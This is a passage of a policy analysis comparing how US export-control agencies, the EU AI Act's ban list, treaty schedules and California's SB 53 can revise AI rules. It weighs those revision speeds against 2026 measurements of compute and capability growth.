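Under a 1993 executive order, agencies send significant rules to the White House budget office, which can take 90 days or more to review them. This review can delay a rule even when the agency doesn't have to seek public comment. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the office a rule replacing parts of an earlier AI chip policy (*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, Chemical Facility Security News blog, 2026), but withdrew it on 13 March (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, same blog, 2026).

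Congress has weaker controls. The administration must give the responsible Senate and House committees advance notice, according to PolicyRisk's *§4821 Administrative Procedure*. The Congressional Review Act also requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for passing a resolution to overturn it. But the President can veto the resolution, so the procedure works mainly against rules left by a previous administration.

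The remote access bill would add little to these powers. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep the committees informed of planned rules, including their expected economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

### AI rules that agencies never finished

Even BIS works more slowly when it relies on a different statute. In September 2024 it proposed that American companies report every three months on AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on the large computing clusters that could train them. The reports would have included companies' security measures and safety test results. BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies for defence, which ordinarily requires at least 30 days of public comment.

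BIS took more than ten months to propose the rule after President Biden ordered the reporting in October 2023. Comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

A second proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS had not published a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. The rule might have helped show how many Chinese companies were renting American chips before BIS restricted the practice.

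A slow procedure gives the public more say, but an election may come before the rule is finished. If a rule takes four years, the average GAO found, an administration that starts it on its first day would finish it as its term ends.

### How courts would treat an agency revising AI bans

Suppose Congress banned AI systems that "manipulate" people and put an agency in charge of the ban. The agency later finds that companies are selling companion chatbots that discourage users from ending conversations, and it wants to add this practice to the banned list.

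Before 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a law means. A court would therefore ask whether the chatbot's behaviour is manipulation under the best reading of the word. It might consider the agency's expertise but would not have to accept the agency's answer.

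The agency would be safer if the statute expressly let it add practices that meet stated criteria, such as evidence of serious harm to users. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to delegate decisions in this way. A court would then check that the agency had stayed within the criteria and given sound reasons, and a well-documented addition could pass that test. If the agency instead had to rely on one vague word in the statute, every new entry would be open to dispute.

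The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court set it out most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case on power station emissions. Adding one manipulative design feature to a list would probably not be a major question, but banning all companion chatbots might be.

Even when an agency can lawfully use an emergency procedure, Congress must have authorised what the rule does. On 5 November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. It used a statutory power to issue emergency standards without prior public comment. The Supreme Court blocked the standard 69 days later because it doubted that Congress had authorised the agency to regulate public health so broadly.

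### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close partners faced few restrictions, China and other countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out, and most other countries faced limits on quantity. The basic limit for each of these other countries was 790 million in total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

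The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. The control applied only to certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued in response to a question from Congress. One version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and another as "initiated".

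The difference mattered because the rule was still law. The department told GAO that the rule would remain in the federal regulations until BIS formally removed it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the promise not to enforce did count. The promise applied to every company the Diffusion Rule covered and, in practice, set aside their duties. The Congressional Review Act therefore required the department to send it to Congress first, which the department had not done. The department argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion, but GAO disagreed because the order to staff was definite and was not part of a process for seeking comments. Courts generally do not enforce the Act, however, so the decision had little practical effect.

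Abandoning the Diffusion Rule by press release also opened a gap. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyers were in other countries. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Once the department stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not be sure that the older requirement still applied.

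On 31 May 2026, 383 days after the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for these licences, but allowed legitimate data centres to go on using chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips Chinese companies received in the meantime.

BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on 19 November 2026, in the interim final rule on remote access. The Diffusion Rule had been in the regulations for 675 days without enforcement. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

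### Does skipping comment make rules less durable?

Some BIS rules made without public comment have lasted, while others, such as the Diffusion Rule, have not.

| Rule | Took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made abroad for Huawei | May 2020 | Tightened after three months, and kept by the next president |
| AI chip limits | October 2022 | Tightened in 2023, and kept by the next president with some later easing |
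| Firearms exports | May 2024 | Rescinded after 16 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Abandoned after four months |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended after 42 days |

The table covers only five rules, but all of them skipped prior comment, so skipping it can't explain why two lasted and three did not. Political support is a better explanation. Both parties wanted to restrict Huawei and China's access to advanced chips, so a new president had little reason to reverse those rules. The firearms rule was a Biden policy that the Trump administration did not support. BIS removed it in another rule that took effect on publication, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule and Revises ECCNs for Firearms* (2025) describes. The same administration that made the Affiliates Rule suspended it in exchange for concessions from China.

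The ordinary process makes rules harder to repeal. An agency must normally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as it did to make it, and must justify the change. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had not adequately explained its decision. Export controls lack this protection even if BIS takes comments before issuing them, because section 1762 also exempts their repeal from these requirements.

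Earlier consultation might still have helped the Diffusion Rule, because officials could have heard the allies' objections while there was time to change the limits. But if BIS had only proposed the rule in January 2025, the new administration could have dropped it as easily as it dropped the reporting rule. The Biden administration instead put the rule straight into force, and its successor took 22 months to remove it.

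## How can the European Union change its list of banned AI practices?

The European Union can change its list of banned AI practices, which is in Article 5 of the AI Act, only by passing new legislation. The European Commission can revise some other parts of the Act by delegated act, but for Article 5 it can only review the list once a year and propose a bill. The first addition, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Parliament and the Council could move that quickly because they were already negotiating other amendments to the Act.

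### What the Commission can change by itself

The Act treats AI systems differently according to their risk. Article 5 bans certain practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications. Companies may sell systems for these uses only if the systems meet requirements on matters like testing and human oversight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a compute threshold helps identify these models.

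| Part of the Act | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Parliament and Council | Full legislation |
| Areas of high-risk use (Annex III headings) | Parliament and Council | Full legislation |
| High-risk uses within those areas (Annex III) | Commission | Delegated act under Article 7 |
| Compute threshold for general-purpose models | Commission | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
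| Guidelines on what the bans mean | Commission | No vote by Parliament or Council |

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed and belongs to one of the annex's eight areas, which include employment, education and policing. To remove a use, the Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce protection overall.

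Only legislation can add a ninth area to Annex III. This could matter for chatbots that offer emotional support, which one member state asked about in 2025. The Commission replied that most of them did not fit any use now listed in the annex, and it is not obvious which of the eight existing areas could cover them.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute threshold as hardware and training methods improve, but a new threshold would help only if compute is still a good indicator of capability.

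Both kinds of delegated act follow Article 97, which Parliament and the Council updated in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a delegated act enters into force unless either institution objects within three months. That is a month longer than usual for EU laws, and either institution can extend it by another three. The act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object. Objecting takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so the change takes effect if neither institution reaches its required majority.

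Changing Annex III quickly would achieve little at present, because the same regulation postponed the duties on Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A use the Commission added today would carry no duties for about a year.

### Why a ban takes legislation

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, but it does not define the essential ones. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that essential elements include political choices that require weighing conflicting interests. It added that rules allowing serious interference with people's fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement.

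AI bans fit that description fairly well. A ban takes a product off the market, whereas a high-risk listing attaches conditions to it, and breaching a ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the new bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argued that the interference was justified, which is the kind of judgement the treaty leaves to elected members and governments.

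The treaty may allow some delegation over Article 5. The legislature could have made the main political choices itself and let the Commission add practices that meet detailed criteria, as it does for Annex III. A court might have accepted that, but the legislature has not tried it. In July 2026 it gave the Commission new delegated powers, including one to lift some high-risk duties from products that equivalent rules already cover, but none over the bans.

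### The first annual review

Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Article 5 and Annex III need amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, a page on its AI Act help site, the Commission must also review the areas in Annex III by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029, and then repeat each review every four years.

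The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year, but only while it holds its delegated powers under Article 97. Those powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the duty to review the bans would end when the powers expired, even though those powers do not cover the bans.

*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission missed its first review deadline, in August 2025. The Commission published the review on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

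The Act sets out criteria for changing Annex III but none for Article 5, so the Commission had to infer a test from the law's purpose. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), a change to the bans requires both of the following:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not cover it.
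2. A gap remains even after taking other EU laws into account.

The second condition stops Article 5 from duplicating consumer, criminal or data protection law. A practice that is already illegal can still meet the condition, because the Commission accepts that other laws may have different aims and enforcement methods and so leave part of the problem unsolved.

The Commission consulted the member states in May 2025, three months after the bans began to apply. Most of those present saw no need to change Article 5, and nine confirmed this in writing. They thought a change would be premature because they had little experience with the bans and the enforcement rules would not apply until August 2026.

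A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses, and just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed new bans. The Commission counted the rest as content with the list, but that group included everyone who skipped the question. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, so many respondents may have had no view on the bans.

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission used a database of AI incidents that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, compiles mostly from news reports. It examined 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Nearly half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 30 per cent deserved closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those (about 750 incidents) were relevant to Article 5. The newest data was almost a year old when the review came out.

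Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, were the clearest gap the Commission found. It considered whether the systems that make them might fall under two existing bans, one on AI that manipulates or deceives people and one on AI that exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The Commission concluded that neither applied, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour, and a victim may not know that the image exists. The Commission called this a "potential regulatory gap" that needed further analysis.

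The Commission was less receptive to other suggestions. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration control, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules were insufficient. But those rules had not begun to apply, so there could be almost no evidence of how well they worked. On this reasoning, a practice already on the high-risk list will not get a serious review until at least 2028.

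The Commission also wrote that it could evaluate Article 5 properly only after the bans had applied for at least a year. They had applied for more than 15 months when it published this, but nobody had yet enforced them, and the Commission had gathered most of its evidence in the first half of 2025. Its second review is due in 2026.

### The first change to Article 5

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make and post vast numbers of sexualised images of real people, according to The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026). xAI restricted the feature after widespread criticism.

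EU law already covered some of this conduct. The Star notes that a 2024 directive on violence against women made it an offence to produce such images with AI without the subject's consent. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that EU and British regulators also opened formal investigations into X and xAI under content moderation and online safety rules. But these laws mainly address the person who makes an image or the platform that spreads it, and they did not stop a company from selling the tool.

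Parliament and the Council banned such tools through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill that did not originally address sexual images. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay its high-risk duties. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, credits one of its own amendments with introducing the ban. Two parliamentary committees backed the ban in March 2026, as RTÉ reported. On 26 March, the full Parliament approved its position on the bill by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the final text on 7 May, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) described its terms the next day. Thirteen days after the deal, the Commission published its review, which identified the gap.

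| Step | Date | Days since Article 5 first applied |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 0 |
| Commission proposes the omnibus bill | 19 November 2025 | 290 |
| Grok scandal | January 2026 | About 350 |
| Parliament adopts its position, with the ban | 26 March 2026 | 417 |
| Parliament and Council negotiators agree | 7 May 2026 | 459 |
| Regulation published | 24 July 2026 | 537 |
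| New bans apply | 2 December 2026 | 668 |

The closing time depends on when we start counting. Nudification apps are older than the AI Act, so the usual method counts from the date Article 5 began to apply, which gives 668 days, or 22 months. Someone who thinks Article 5 was never meant to cover sexual images might count from the Grok scandal instead, which gives about eleven months. The eleven-month figure is a better measure of how fast the legislature can react when it wants to.

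Negotiators needed only about four of those eleven months to agree on a text. Another 78 days passed before publication, and then companies had 131 days to adapt their systems. The rest of the regulation took effect three days after publication, because the high-risk duties it postponed would otherwise have begun on 2 August. Parliament and the Council had to finish the bill by the summer to meet that deadline, which also sped up the ban.

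A gap that appears when no suitable bill is in progress will probably take longer to close. The Commission would first have to draft a proposal, and Parliament and the Council would then have to start negotiating without a deadline.

### What the new bans cover

One of the new bans covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second ban covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, whether or not it shows a real child. The second ban has exceptions for activities such as police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

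A company breaks either ban if it sells a system intended for making such material. It can also break the ban with a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it. A person or business using a system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, so accidental results do not count.

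The rule on safeguards can become stricter without an amendment. According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing it. As filters improve, a generator that complied in 2026 may no longer comply in 2028. A fixed list of approved filters would have needed constant updating.

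The definition of an intimate image is more rigid. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if they reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. A tool that edits a photograph of a colleague to show her in a bikini would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, though she may find the picture just as humiliating as an intimate one. The preamble also excludes cartoonish images, and edits to an existing intimate picture that do not make it more revealing, such as changing the background.

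It is also unclear whether the bans cover websites that direct people to these tools. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found that 50 members, 46 of them women, appeared in sexual deepfakes or had their names associated with them. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

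Other laws may be better suited to gateway pages, because these pages are not AI systems. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

### Did the ban go through the wrong process?

In June 2026, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, published *The AI Omnibus* with Amnesty International, Access Now and others. The paper accepts that the harms are "real and severe" but objects that the legislature "rushed" the bans and put them into a bill that was supposed to make only technical simplifications. It argues that the proper route was the annual review under Article 112, with public consultation and a careful study of whether a ban was the best remedy. It also warns that loose wording about intimacy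 could affect sex workers, sexual health information and security research.

The groups also complained that victims were treated unequally. Emotion recognition in policing and migration, which they have long wanted to ban, drew less political attention and stayed legal. European companies may also still export systems they cannot sell at home. EDRi argues that a popular ban made the package look protective even though it weakened the Act in other ways.

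Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead the negotiations for Parliament, had already given the sponsors' answer in May, when he told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the omnibus was an opportunity to fill it. In March he had called the ban something that citizens "expect of the co-legislators", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The more technical defence in the regulation's preamble is that a clear ban helps companies understand their obligations and so fits a bill about implementing the Act.

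EDRi's procedural argument is weaker than it first appears. Article 112 requires the Commission to assess the bans and, if necessary, propose a change, but it doesn't provide a separate way to adopt one, so Parliament and the Council would have had to pass a law either way. The annual review was already late. If they had waited for it, they would have had no finding to act on until 20 May, and that finding was only that further analysis was needed.

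The objection about scrutiny is more persuasive. According to EDRi, the bill had no thorough impact assessment. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion on it on 20 January 2026, two months before Parliament adopted its position. Careful drafting matters because an overly broad ban is also hard to correct when every correction takes legislation. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group that later signed EDRi's paper, supported a ban in April but called for precise wording. *Addition to the AI Act*, the group's policy brief (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), asked the legislature to make sure that the ban would not apply to legitimate uses.

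Attaching the ban to another bill also made it harder to vote on each question separately. Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Only 23 members had abstained in March. Members who wanted the ban but opposed the delays could not vote for one without the other in the final vote, though the totals don't show whether this is why abstentions rose.

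### How guidelines change the reach of a ban

The Commission can influence what Article 5 covers in practice, without amending it, by publishing guidelines on how it interprets the bans. It issued the first set in February 2025, the month the original bans began to apply. Guidelines are the Commission's quickest tool because they need no vote in Parliament or the Council and have no objection period.

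Guidelines work best where the wording of a ban is general. In its 2026 review, the European Commission took the view that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation already cover the most harmful addictive designs, and might cover some companion chatbots and AI scams. Guidelines can list such practices as examples. A company whose product matches an example then has good reason to change it, and a national authority has a basis for opening an investigation. The bans on manipulation apply only where there is significant harm, so guidance on how large a financial loss must be to qualify could determine whether many scams are banned.

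The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two new bans on 2 December 2026 and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Guidance could particularly affect developers of open-weight image models, which users can often retrain on explicit pictures with modest effort. If such retraining counts as "significant technical modification", the original developer is probably not responsible for the result. If it doesn't, the developer may need safeguards that survive retraining, which are hard to build.

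Guidelines cannot add a practice that the wording of Article 5 does not cover, so the Commission could not deal with nudification apps by reinterpreting the ban on manipulation. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The EU courts expect the Commission to follow its guidelines or explain why it has not, but a national court can disagree with them, so a company that relied on a generous reading in the guidelines could still lose its case.

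The guidelines may have more influence in practice than their legal status suggests. The Act requires member states to take them into account when they set and apply penalties. The Commission's AI Office also has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and for those built into very large online platforms. Grok appears to fit both descriptions, so the Commission would enforce the ban against it under guidelines it wrote.

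The new bans already apply, but the Commission cannot finish the guidelines until after the comment period closes in January. Until then, companies have only the regulation and the draft guidelines to help them judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

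## Can any revision cycle keep pace with AI?

A revision cycle can keep pace with AI only for rules that still work when they are somewhat out of date. A yearly treaty procedure is too slow for most limits on computing power or capability, but a ban on a particular use of AI can often stay unchanged for years. The European Union took 22 months to add nudification tools to its banned practices. Whether that was slow depends on how much AI changed in the meantime.

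### A simple model of delay

Suppose a regime's members meet once a year, consider only proposals filed at least six months before the meeting, and make decisions that take effect six months after it. These terms resemble those for adjustments under the Montreal Protocol. Suppose also that a gap appears at a random time, somebody files a proposal to close it the same day, and nobody objects.

1. The next filing deadline is up to 12 months away, or six months on average.
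2. The notice period takes another six months.
3. The wait for entry into force takes six more.

The gap therefore stays open for 12 to 24 months, and for 18 months on average. For other timetables,

average delay = M/2 + N + E

where M is the number of months between meetings, N is the notice period and E is the wait between a decision and its entry into force. Cutting a month from the notice period or the wait saves a full month, while cutting a month from the interval between meetings saves only half. A regime that could meet on any day would still need 12 months if it kept the other two periods.

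The real Protocol is a little slower, because its six-month wait begins only when the depositary sends the notice. The first four rounds of adjustments, adopted between 1990 and 1997, took nearly nine months on average to enter into force, which would raise the average delay to almost 21 months.

### How much AI changes in 18 months

The research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In November it estimated that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g^(d/12) in d months.

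| Timetable | Average delay | Growth at 2.5 times a year | Growth at 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting every two years, six months' notice, six months' wait | 24 months | 6.3 | 21 |
| Meeting every year, same notice and wait | 18 months | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| Two meetings a year, same notice and wait | 15 months | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Four meetings a year, one month's notice, one month's wait | 3.5 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |

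Under the yearly timetable, people who use AI agents to exploit a gap could on average draw on ten times as much capacity when the rule takes effect as when the gap opened. The capacity figures are totals for the whole industry, so they indicate how far a practice could spread, not how dangerous any one system has become. Doubling the number of meetings helps much less than shortening the other two periods.

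The same arithmetic shows how often a rule needs updating. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, a number that must stay within a factor of k of it must be revised before the data behind it are more than 12 × ln k / ln g months old. For a factor of two, the limit is nine months at the slower growth rate and five and a half at the faster one. For a factor of ten, it is 30 months and 18 months.

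A number set under the yearly timetable is a year old when it takes effect and two years old when the next one replaces it. Over those two years, it would stay within a factor of ten of a quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year, but not of one that grows 4.6-fold a year.

All of this assumes that officials act at once, and they often do not. The Bureau of Industry and Security can change a rule within days, yet it took about 44 months to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Growth of 2.5 times a year compounds to a factor of about 29 over that period, and no change to the meeting schedule would make up for such a long delay.

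### What researchers measured in 2026

Computing capacity is only an input, so AI systems can improve faster or more slowly than the supply of chips grows. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many standard tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dates the acceleration to April 2024.

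Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on that index in November 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. That gain of about 20 points exceeds the 14 points a year that the group had measured since September 2024. Two models are weak evidence of a new trend, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the estimate is right, the models now improve about as much during an 18-month regulatory delay as they would have in 36 months at the earlier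 pace.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, so the 18 months could be equivalent to anywhere from 20 to 52 months at that pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

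Most of these measurements also cover tasks whose answers a computer or an examiner can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

AI models clearly got better at cyberattacks during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether models can break into them unaided. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By 1 December, two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

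*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack. No defenders were working to stop the model, and a setup error gave it extra access at the start. Even so, the step from the easy network to the hard one took less than eight months, less than the minimum delay under the yearly timetable.

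The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his staff had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The range did distinguish the new models from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt. But a test that every new model passes cannot show which of them is more dangerous, so regulators who rely on such tests have to allow time to build the next one.

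Measuring progress takes time even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR had unusual access to internal data, yet its review came out 113 days after that date. The model of delay above allows no time for measurement. Detection may also get slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

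A regulator has limited time before a capability spreads beyond the few companies that first develop it. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. With that lag, a regime that needs at least a year to act would still be deciding when comparable models became available for download. It could then regulate new releases but could not recall copies people already had.

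### Why compute thresholds drift

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 training operations, and California's law on frontier models sets its own at 10^26. These thresholds become worse proxies for danger over time for several reasons, some of which make them too high and others too low.

As training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold meant to single out a few exceptional models ends up covering fairly ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, to 10^26 in about 17 months. The largest training run the group knew of when it published this estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the EU threshold.

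As developers improve their data and training methods, they need fewer operations to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold comes to cover too little. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take fewer than 10^25 after about 25 months, and a new model with that capability would fall below both thresholds.

The count leaves out compute used after training, when an operator can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have many copies try it at once and keep the best result. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), puts the compute that AI companies use to run their own models at something like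 10,000 times what the public uses. The figure is loose, but it illustrates that the same model can be far more capable for some users than for others.

More recent evidence supports Pistillo and Villalobos's warning that training compute is an imprecise measure. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so a regulator who watched only training compute would have missed that acceleration. The change of pace in 2024 also coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering and so use more compute per run.

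Revising the threshold cannot solve all these problems at once. Raising it exempts more ordinary models but also misses more of the efficient, dangerous ones, while lowering it catches more of both. The EU AI Act eases the problem by letting the Commission designate capable models below the threshold and change the threshold itself by delegated act.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also provides for regular review of its definitions. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

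By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update these definitions. It must consider technical developments, the scientific literature and the thresholds that other governments use. It must also consider how easily a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those last two criteria favour keeping some measure of compute, because a developer can plan how many operations to use but may not learn what a model can do until after training it.

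The department cannot change the definitions itself. If it recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027 and the legislature passed an ordinary bill that year, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028. A problem that arose at a random point in the year would come six months before the next report on average, and the law would take effect 12 months after that report. The total is 18 months, as in the treaty example, and frontier training compute would grow about elevenfold in that time at Epoch AI's rate. The legislature could act faster by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

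A yearly report has some value even without the power to act on it. It gives legislators a fixed occasion to consider the threshold and would make it harder for them to say they hadn't been told it was out of date.

### Thresholds indexed in advance

Lawmakers can avoid some revisions by writing the expected changes into the rule. The Montreal Protocol's schedules, for example, set limits on HFCs for dates as late as 2047. A compute threshold could work the same way, starting at 10^26 operations and rising fivefold on the same date each year.

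A training compute threshold that rose fivefold each year would work well if growth stayed reasonably steady. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the growth of training compute is four to six times a year. After three years at any rate in that range, the rising threshold would still be within a factor of two of its intended position, while a fixed threshold would be too low by a factor of 64 to 216.

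However, growth is not always steady. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a legislature had indexed a capacity limit to the 2023 rate, the limit would have been almost six times too high within two years. A fixed limit would have been about six times too low, so indexing to the wrong rate would have been no better than not indexing at all.

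Capability may be even harder to forecast. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. A legislature could tie the threshold to a measured quantity instead of a forecast, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. But companies often keep their training compute secret, and a developer would not know in advance which threshold applied to a model that takes months to train.

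Lawmakers also have to decide what they want to hold constant. A law aimed at the few most advanced developers needs a threshold that rises with the size of their training runs. If the aim is to catch every model that could help an amateur break into a company network, for example, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. The performance test in the early draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 would have served the second aim.

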